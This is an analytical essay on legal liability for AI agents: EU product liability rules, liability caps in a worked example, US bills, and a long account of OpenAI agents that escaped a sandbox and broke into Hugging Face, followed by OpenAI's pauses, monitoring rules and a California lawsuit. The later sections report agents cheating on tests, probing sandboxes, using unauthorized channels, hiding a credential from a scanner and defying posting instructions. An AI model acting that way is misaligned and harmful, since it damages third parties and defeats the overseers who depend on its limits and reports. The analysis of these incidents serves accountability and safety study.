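From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply no-fault liability to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the old directive covered products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product launched that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date to 8 December.

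A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour is liable for harm the product causes. It will therefore be about as hard for a European seller to blame the agent as it is for a Californian one.

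A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. If a defective model from another developer caused the problem, the victim can also claim against that developer, and can recover the full amount from either company. A seller cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract. It can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may withdraw this defence, and Finland has never allowed it.

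The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim involving a complex system. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but this will be harder if it has kept poor records of what its agents did, so companies have a reason to improve their logs.

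These advantages apply only to claims for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. If an agent wrecked a freelance designer's laptop, she could claim for the laptop as long as she also used it privately. She could claim for her family photographs, but not for her clients' drawings or an address book she used for both work and private contacts.

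Even her claim for the photographs might be small. If she had a backup and could restore them for free, she would normally have no financial loss. Without one, she could claim what a data recovery firm charged her, but compensation for the sentimental value would depend on her country's law. A private person cannot use the directive to claim for a purely financial loss, such as money that an agent sends to the wrong account.

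### Late laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive binds governments, and a claimant normally can't enforce it against a private company until national law puts it into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed such laws. Another twelve countries had draft laws, and seven had taken early steps. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

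Germany's parliament later scheduled a vote on its product liability bill for 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the bill had passed. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that German consumers will be able to claim for lost data from 9 December. In Austria, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austrian courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but until parliament acts, an Austrian whose files an agent deletes will be less sure of compensation than a German.

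The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. That leaves negligence to each country. The directive would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove by helping claimants obtain evidence and show causation, but it would not have changed which losses national law compensates. The rental firms in the invented case would have gained little from it in Germany, where negligence law usually does not cover purely financial loss, and more in France, which has no general bar on compensating such loss.

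The withdrawal is still controversial. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which have yet to take effect. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and their fines don't compensate victims.

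### When the loss is only money

Courts in many countries usually refuse negligence claims for financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In an English case from 1972, a contractor cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steelworks recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for the further batches it could have melted while the power was off. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because a gas leak drove local residents from their homes.

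Judges give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that one careless act can cost thousands of people money, and there is no obvious point at which liability should end. If a booking system fails, the rental firms lose income, their customers miss meetings, and the people they were going to meet may lose business too. The second is that judges expect companies to protect themselves through contracts and insurance. This reason is less convincing for AI agents, because a small company can rarely negotiate a large vendor's terms and its insurer may now exclude AI losses.

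Moffatt's loss was also purely financial. Negligent misrepresentation is an established exception to the rule because the defendant could expect the person it addressed to rely on its statement, which keeps the number of possible claimants small. A chatbot that gives a customer false information can fall within the exception. An agent that silently deletes a database probably can't, since it gives the victims no statement to rely on.

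The victims of a deletion could instead argue that the data was their property. If a court agreed, they could claim much as the steelworks did for its spoiled metal. But courts have not settled whether deleting data counts as property damage. Rental firms whose bookings are stored on another company's servers might also have to show that the records belong to them.

### The deleted bookings

In the earlier example, the booking-software company loses $400,000 and the rental firms lose $600,000. If there are 40 of these firms and they share the loss equally, each loses $15,000. If stranded travellers also spend an extra $100,000 on taxis and more expensive cars, the total loss is $1.1m. The example also assumes that the travellers' rental contracts entitle them only to a refund.

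The rental firms' best claim is for breach of contract. They can argue that the software company promised to store their bookings with reasonable care and broke that promise by leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it. Each firm pays $3,000 a year for the software, and the contract caps the company's liability at twelve months' fees, as is common in the software business. Each firm therefore recovers $3,000 of its $15,000 loss, and the 40 firms recover $120,000 in total.

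The firms could not avoid this limit by suing in negligence, because such caps usually cover negligence claims too, and negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses like theirs. That rule would also apply to a claim against the agent's vendor, even though the firms have no contract with the vendor and so are not bound by its cap. In Europe, they could not use the Product Liability Directive because it compensates only individuals, and even a sole trader among them would be claiming for business data, which the directive excludes.

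The travellers have even less chance. They never agreed to the software company's terms, so no cap applies to them, but they also have no contract with the company and have lost only money. If the missing booking had led to someone's injury, that person would have a much stronger claim, because negligence law compensates injury and a contract can't cap a claim by someone who never agreed to it.

The software company then turns to the vendor that sold it the agent. It has paid the vendor $6,000 in the past year, and the vendor's terms cap liability at that amount. The vendor may owe nothing if its terms make customers responsible for reviewing the agent's commands. If it does pay the full $6,000, the software company is still left with a loss of $514,000, which is its own $400,000 loss plus the $120,000 it paid the rental firms, minus the vendor's payment.

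The table compares this result with two others. In the second column, the rental firms' contracts contain no cap. In the third, neither contract contains one, and a court blames the software company and the vendor equally. The table leaves out legal fees and insurance.

| Who bears the loss | Both caps | Only the vendor's cap | No caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | $514,000 | $994,000 | $500,000 |
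| Agent's vendor | $6,000 | $6,000 | $500,000 |
| Rental firms | $480,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Travellers | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Software company's s | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Vendor's s | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.45 |

Suppose such a deletion has a 2% chance of happening each year, and an approval step that costs the software company $15,000 a year in engineers' time would prevent it. Without the step, the expected harm to everyone is $22,000 a year, so the step passes Shavell's test. But with both caps in place, the company's own expected loss is only $10,280, and it drops the step unless it also fears bad publicity. If it had to compensate its customers in full, its expected loss would be $19,880 and it would keep the step.

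The vendor's incentives change even more. It expects to pay $120 a year for this customer's accidents with its cap, and would expect to pay $10,000 without it. Suppose the vendor could prevent most such deletions by making its agent stop before any destructive command, at a cost of $500 a year per customer. It would have a financial reason to do so only without the cap.

### Whether liability makes companies careful

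The case for liability is strongest for deployers. Even with both caps, the software company bears nearly half the loss, and it decides where to keep its tokens and whether a person reviews the agent's commands. The economic argument for liability is that it should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. A deployer can often do that by using a narrower credential or keeping a separate backup, which the vendor cannot arrange for it.

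Legal claims can also lead a company to act before any ruling. In February 2023, a year before the tribunal's decision, an Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the misleading answer so it could update the chatbot. This is weak evidence that liability had an effect, though, because a sensible airline would correct a wrong answer even if nobody could sue.

The main objection is that contracts move the loss away from the companies that build agents. A vendor can cap what it owes a deployer, and the deployer can cap what it owes its own customers. People outside these contracts keep their right to sue, but the financial-loss rule often makes that right worthless. The vendor in the example shapes how the agent behaves for all its customers but pays about half a percent of the loss.

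Banks have also tried to move losses onto their customers. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October 2026 that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's block on outside agents the same day (Hong 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The EU's new product rules also would not help a customer whose agent pays the wrong person.

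Defenders of freedom of contract would answer that a vendor without a liability cap would charge more, and that a customer that can cheaply protect itself may prefer the lower price. Vendors have also accepted more liability when enough customers wanted it. From 2023, several large AI companies promised to cover business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. A bank that buys thousands of licences might win similar protection against an agent's mistakes.

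This answer works well for large customers that understand the risk. A small company like the one in the example usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and it can't easily judge how often an agent will go looking for a token. The travellers had no part in setting the price. Liability therefore seems likely to make deployers somewhat more careful about permissions, and to give vendors a strong reason to improve their agents mainly where a mistake could injure people or a large customer has negotiated better terms.

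### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive, and members of Congress disagree about whether federal law should strengthen state rules or override them. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a House draft that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

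Either draft could affect California's AB 316, depending on the draft's wording. A court might treat AB 316 as an AI law, because it applies only to AI, or as part of the state's general negligence law, which many such proposals leave alone. If Congress overrode AB 316, companies could again try to argue that an agent had acted by itself, though judges would not have to accept the argument.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some politicians wanted to expand liability for AI harms. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties pushed to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's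 draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

A new duty of care would help the rental firms only if Congress also let private companies sue under it and claim for purely financial loss. Otherwise, an agent's vendor could clearly breach the duty and still owe nobody more than the amount in its terms of service.

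## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

A developer whose contracts limit its liability to customers may still restrict its own agents for other reasons, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. In July, agents taking an internal security test left their sandbox and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test, and most of them ran on a research model the company had never planned to release.

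Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products. The failure began in the research side of a leading developer, which is where *AI 2027* sets its handover to AI. OpenAI's response therefore bears directly on how plausible that scenario is.

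### Weaker safeguards inside the company

OpenAI ran the July evaluation without any of the protections that customers get with its models. For customers, a system prompt gives the model standing instructions, and the software around the model, called a harness, controls how it uses tools. A second model reviews risky actions, and classifiers look for dangerous activity.

Some of the gap was deliberate. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had left its safeguards off because the evaluation measured the most a model could do in a cyberattack, and a model that refuses to attack will score badly however able it is. That justifies turning off refusals, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding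 work, but not these evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had underestimated the model, according to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during this kind of evaluation. ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. If agents attacked in one run out of 100 without them, 50,000 runs would produce 500 attacks without them and fewer than five with them. Written instructions did not protect Jason Lemkin or PocketOS, but OpenAI's result suggests that instructions and a good harness together prevent most bad behaviour. A developer that runs agents on a huge scale would still see some attacks.

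OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This finding is less reliable, because OpenAI had revised the system by then and knew what to look for.

The difference between the two settings makes commercial sense. If a customer's agent attacks another company, the customer can complain publicly, sue or move to a competitor. A model used only in research has no customers, so OpenAI had less reason to expect the model's mistakes to damage its reputation. Safeguards can also slow an experiment or spoil a measurement. Under the earlier rule for dropping an approval step, R looked small and V looked large until the agents reached another company's servers.

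### Warnings in May and June

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet without permission. The people who later led the security response did not know how far this had gone. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' messages. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

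In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team removed some exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let evaluations resume. Within days, the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, about eight weeks after their activity was first noticed.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. In fairness to the staff, a company that runs thousands of experiments probably gets many strange alerts that lead nowhere, and stopping an evaluation definitely loses time, while the benefit is uncertain. But OpenAI had the information it needed and no rule that obliged anyone to act on it. The person who would have lost time by stopping the evaluation could see that loss at once, while Hugging Face, which would suffer much of the harm if it continued, knew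 nothing about it.

### An earlier pause

OpenAI had withdrawn one model's permissions before the break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them.

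In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. On another task, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so.

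OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. The monitor can halt a session until the user reviews it. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

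This closely matches the gradual approach that Narayanan and Kapoor expect of organisations, and it happened inside a leading developer. But OpenAI alone decided when the model was safe enough. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards missed only actions that the company judged low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model could stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

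OpenAI also applied the lesson only to the model that had prompted it. It published its account on 20 July, the day its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face. The safeguards described in the account were among those OpenAI had left off in the evaluation.

### What OpenAI stopped

Most of the measures that followed concerned *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents in this stage often write and run code, so they need sandboxes like the one the July agents escaped. Another run on the same systems could have led to another break-in.

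The method can also teach a model to cheat. In a run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, found a way to copy the original and received a high score. More training with the same graders could have made the next model worse.

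The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From about 20 July | Some resumed under tighter controls, after case-by-case review |
| The research model behind most of the break-in | July | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to researchers |
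| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Between 20 July and early August | Resumed after two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | No confirmed date for a restart |
| Much of the work on Astra, its next model | From 7 August | Resumed as teams moved each task to more secure systems |

OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure in dollars, and in August its executives would not estimate the delay. The best number it has published is for monitoring, which needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI says this overhead varies a lot from one task to another. The estimate does not count the computing used to update the model during training, so if the agents' tasks took up 60% of a training run's computing, monitoring would add about 12% to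 the total.

The August rules require monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model at the time of the break-in. When the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

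This reverses what happened on 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. It also differs from *AI 2027*, where the fictional OpenBrain puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop. But OpenAI expects this of its own staff, and no outsider can enforce it. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an agent could have an hour before anyone stops it. An hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the intrusion took days, but not at PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

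These measures are closer to the live monitoring and automatic cut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as a middle way than to a rule that a person must approve each of an agent's actions. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

### What kept running

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products. In *Pacing our model development*, it told readers of its policy newsletter, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

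On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It limited Astra to its most secure research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

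These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips. For every 100 chips on those models, about 293 were on others. A week later, the figures were about 41 and 343, so the total had fallen by about 2%, from 393 to 384. Researchers had moved nearly all of the freed capacity to models that the new restrictions did not cover.

The small drop leaves out part of the response's effect, because OpenAI measured it after reinforcement learning had already fallen sharply following the shutdown on 20 July. Work on a weaker model may also be worth less to the company than work on its best one. Still, the figures show that restricting one model does little to slow a developer's overall research unless the developer also limits other uses of the chips.

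Researchers' own use of agents was near a peak during these weeks. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it also had more computing power. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices.

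The pause therefore limited how OpenAI trained and tested its strongest models, but most of its researchers' coding agents kept working. Those agents did not have full research autonomy. People still chose the research priorities, and only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. When agents successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. That share reflects what the agents could do as well as what the company allowed, so it may fall as they improve.

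### Which restraint acted

OpenAI explained the new measures in different ways. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company stressed they were part of a wider tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. Sam Altman said no single event had been decisive. Mowshowitz quotes him as telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as OpenAI intended.

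In other statements, OpenAI tied the measures more closely to the break-in. It wrote in September that it had shut down the service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. In the same document, it said the pause in reinforcement learning came "after the recent Hugging Face incident". The accounts are compatible if the break-in prompted the first measures and evidence about newer models led OpenAI to extend them, and the dates support this reading.

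Damage to OpenAI's own systems best explains the shutdown on 20 July. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A company can't safely run experiments on machines its agents control, and it bears the whole cost of a ruined cluster, so s equals 1 for this part of the loss. But damage alone had not led to a shutdown in early July, when OpenAI repaired the service after an outage and carried on, apparently because the people in charge thought the outage was an ordinary security problem.

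A short halt is also much easier to justify than a permanent limit. V in the earlier rule is a yearly gain, so a two-week halt gives up only about 4% of it. p is also unusually high during those weeks, because the agents have just shown that they can get out. Once engineers have closed the gaps, p falls and the company has less reason to wait. So even a developer that cared only about money would stop briefly after a break-in and then resume.

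Public pressure on OpenAI came too late to explain the first shutdown. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal that its models were responsible until 21 July, a day after the shutdown. OpenAI may have acted partly because it knew the story would come out, in which case the expected damage to its reputation was still a restraint. The publicity probably had more influence on what followed, including how much OpenAI disclosed. It published a long technical report with embarrassing details about missed warnings, which a company under less scrutiny might have withheld.

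Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the break-in had started a broader change in how AI developers thought about safety, and that researchers were seriously concerned. Developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, so a chief executive has to consider their worries even when customers are content. None of the four restraints in the first section quite covers this pressure from researchers.

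Political and legal pressure is harder to connect to the decisions. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, after the company had announced the pause, and California did not sue until November. Lawmakers were calling for a slowdown by September, but President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI has not mentioned insurance or the cost of lawsuits among its reasons.

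The Preparedness Framework is the best explanation for the restrictions on Astra. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the framework requires OpenAI to slow development when a model could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm. OpenAI imposed the extra restrictions specifically on Astra, on the day it found evidence that the model might be at that level. The framework probably does not explain the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, which seems to have ended by then.

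A promise like this restrains OpenAI mainly through reputation, since breaking it in public would make the company's other promises less credible. It also gives staff a written rule to cite when they want to slow down. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the rule and decides when a model has reached the threshold. In August, the company said it would revise the framework and described the revision as an extension. Some of the new safeguards already went further than the framework required, but OpenAI could also relax its rules.

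### Caution at work, or a narrow pause

The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* presents the pause as a public test of AI safety advocates' long-held view that companies should be willing to slow down even in a race. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep going, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic was competing hard, and Chinese developers were close behind. According to 杨, OpenAI had never before chosen to pause the training of its most powerful unreleased models. Altman defended the decision by saying that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum".

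On this view, accountability worked roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. After its agents caused an embarrassing accident, OpenAI gave up time and computing power to make another less likely, although no regulator had ordered it to. It also kept holding back its largest run after closing the known gaps, until it had more evidence that its models would behave. If it had wanted only good publicity, it could have announced the two-week halt and done nothing more.

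Critics reply that OpenAI's "pause" was limited. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls it "narrower than the word implies", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping. The computing power figures that OpenAI later published support this criticism.

There are also doubts about how much outsiders could check. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. OpenAI disclosed both in its own report, but the public has to rely on the company's account of the events that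 reflect worst on its management.

The critics are right that the pause was narrow, but it was still a real restraint, because OpenAI delayed a large training run it had planned. The timing is a stronger objection to the view that the pause shows caution working. OpenAI restricted its research only after agents had broken into another company, even though staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In a takeover scenario, people may be unable to correct any failure that comes after the first one nobody can ignore. The earlier pause of the long-running model is better evidence of caution working, because OpenAI acted then on failures that had done little harm.

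### How long it lasted

Astra reached its first users on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI tightened the restrictions on it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company released it to a limited group of organisations, with wider access to follow within days, and kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. By then, OpenAI had formally rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. A Critical rating therefore slowed the model's development and release by weeks but did not prevent either.

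OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. The decline matters because the August rules depend heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning. But OpenAI thought Astra struggled to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

On 8 September, within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars running about 10,000 agents on an unreleased model, which it described as "significantly more capable" than Astra.

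Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's dates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI heard rumours on Tuesday 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1m prize. It then set its model to work on all the problems still open. The agents had their answer on Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after the first one started, so the run must have begun on the Tuesday or early on the Wednesday, two weeks after OpenAI announced that it was slowing down.

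The run did not break any promise in the August announcement. OpenAI had paused some training, and these agents used a model it had already trained. Its new rules covered evaluations of any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had to monitor the agents if they used tools. Still, a rumour about competitors was enough for OpenAI to start thousands of agents on its strongest model within about a day. This is the competitive pressure that *AI 2027* assumes, although proving a theorem is a much safer task than improving the next AI model.

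A much smaller failure led to OpenAI's second pause later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

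Associated Press coverage, including KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported the pause alongside OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. The disclosure may have added to the pressure to pause, but OpenAI's incident report gives the escape on 20 September as the reason. If that was the reason, the company had become quicker to stop work. In June, staff let an evaluation continue after an alert about agents using a forbidden channel, whereas in September OpenAI halted a far wider range of work after one agent visited a chatbot.

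The second pause was short. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the only source for the date, reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The wider pause became public only on 25 or 26 September, so it may have lasted less than a week. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access while training its most advanced models. OpenAI thus withdrew a permission, and the ban remained in force after the pause ended.

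On 6 October, five days after the reported restart, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It is not publicly known when the model did this work. It could have worked before the September pause, or during it without tools, since the pause on using finished models applied only to work with tools. It may also have done the work after the restart, as five days is long enough for a large effort; the Navier–Stokes run took less than four. The manuscripts show that OpenAI still had enormous computing power for research that autumn, but they don't show that it ignored its own pause.

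It is also unclear whether OpenAI has restarted its largest planned run. Astra's launch does not show that it has. OpenAI said it had built Astra with its largest training run so far, but the run on hold in August was a still larger one for a future model, according to Heath's interview with Altman. The October announcement covered reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, which may or may not include that run. If it restarted with the others on 1 October, OpenAI had held it back for at least six weeks from the announcement on 18 August. That is nearly half of OpenBrain's smallest lead in *AI 2027*, which is three months.

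## Whether the law reaches a developer's internal testing

OpenAI decided for itself when to halt and resume its research. Charlotte Stix and colleagues had drawn attention to this freedom in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They expected developers to use their most capable models inside the company first, especially to speed up AI research, and thought governments had given this internal use far too little attention. They warned that a developer could lose control of such a model, or use it to gain enormous power, before outsiders knew the model existed.

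The law has changed since then. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and mentions internal use. In August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In November, California sued OpenAI over how it tests models that no customer can use.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the non-profit foundation that controls it on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of many people at once. It also accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. *California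 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He writes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could act destructively and deceptively. Yet it removed their safeguards for experiments and ran them in a test environment with exploitable flaws. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

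OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and he promised to keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

Pusateri's reply is a weak legal defence, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to other factories. The reply may even help the state, because if every major developer knew that agents could escape, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

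It is stronger as a complaint about fairness. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might also have had some. OpenAI itself provided the figure of 80 incidents. If disclosure mainly brings lawsuits, a developer has a reason to search less thoroughly for failures and to say less about those it finds.

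California also has leverage over OpenAI that it lacks over most competitors. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI signed a binding agreement when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, such as having an internal committee review each model's safety and security.

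### What the state must prove

To win a public nuisance claim, California must show that OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with the safety or property of a considerable number of people. It must also show that OpenAI caused or helped to cause that interference, which should be fairly easy because OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack.

The number of people affected may be the hardest point. The known attacks hit Hugging Face and a few other organisations, and no injuries are known. Bonta answers that OpenAI's experiments threaten any computer connected to the internet, and his complaint mentions power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge would have to accept a danger to many people in place of actual harm. The 80 incidents could show that the danger is real and continuing, but that depends on how serious they were, because breaking into another company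 and opening a forbidden web page could both count as a loss of control.

A court would decide whether the testing was unreasonable by weighing its danger against its usefulness. OpenAI can argue that the public is safer if developers know how well their models can hack. The state can reply that OpenAI could have run the same test with its monitors switched on.

OpenAI's knowledge matters too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. A manager who "ignored" a warning knew about the danger, but one who "missed" it was at most careless, which might not be enough for liability. OpenAI's account of the warnings in May falls between the two, because some of its staff knew more than others.

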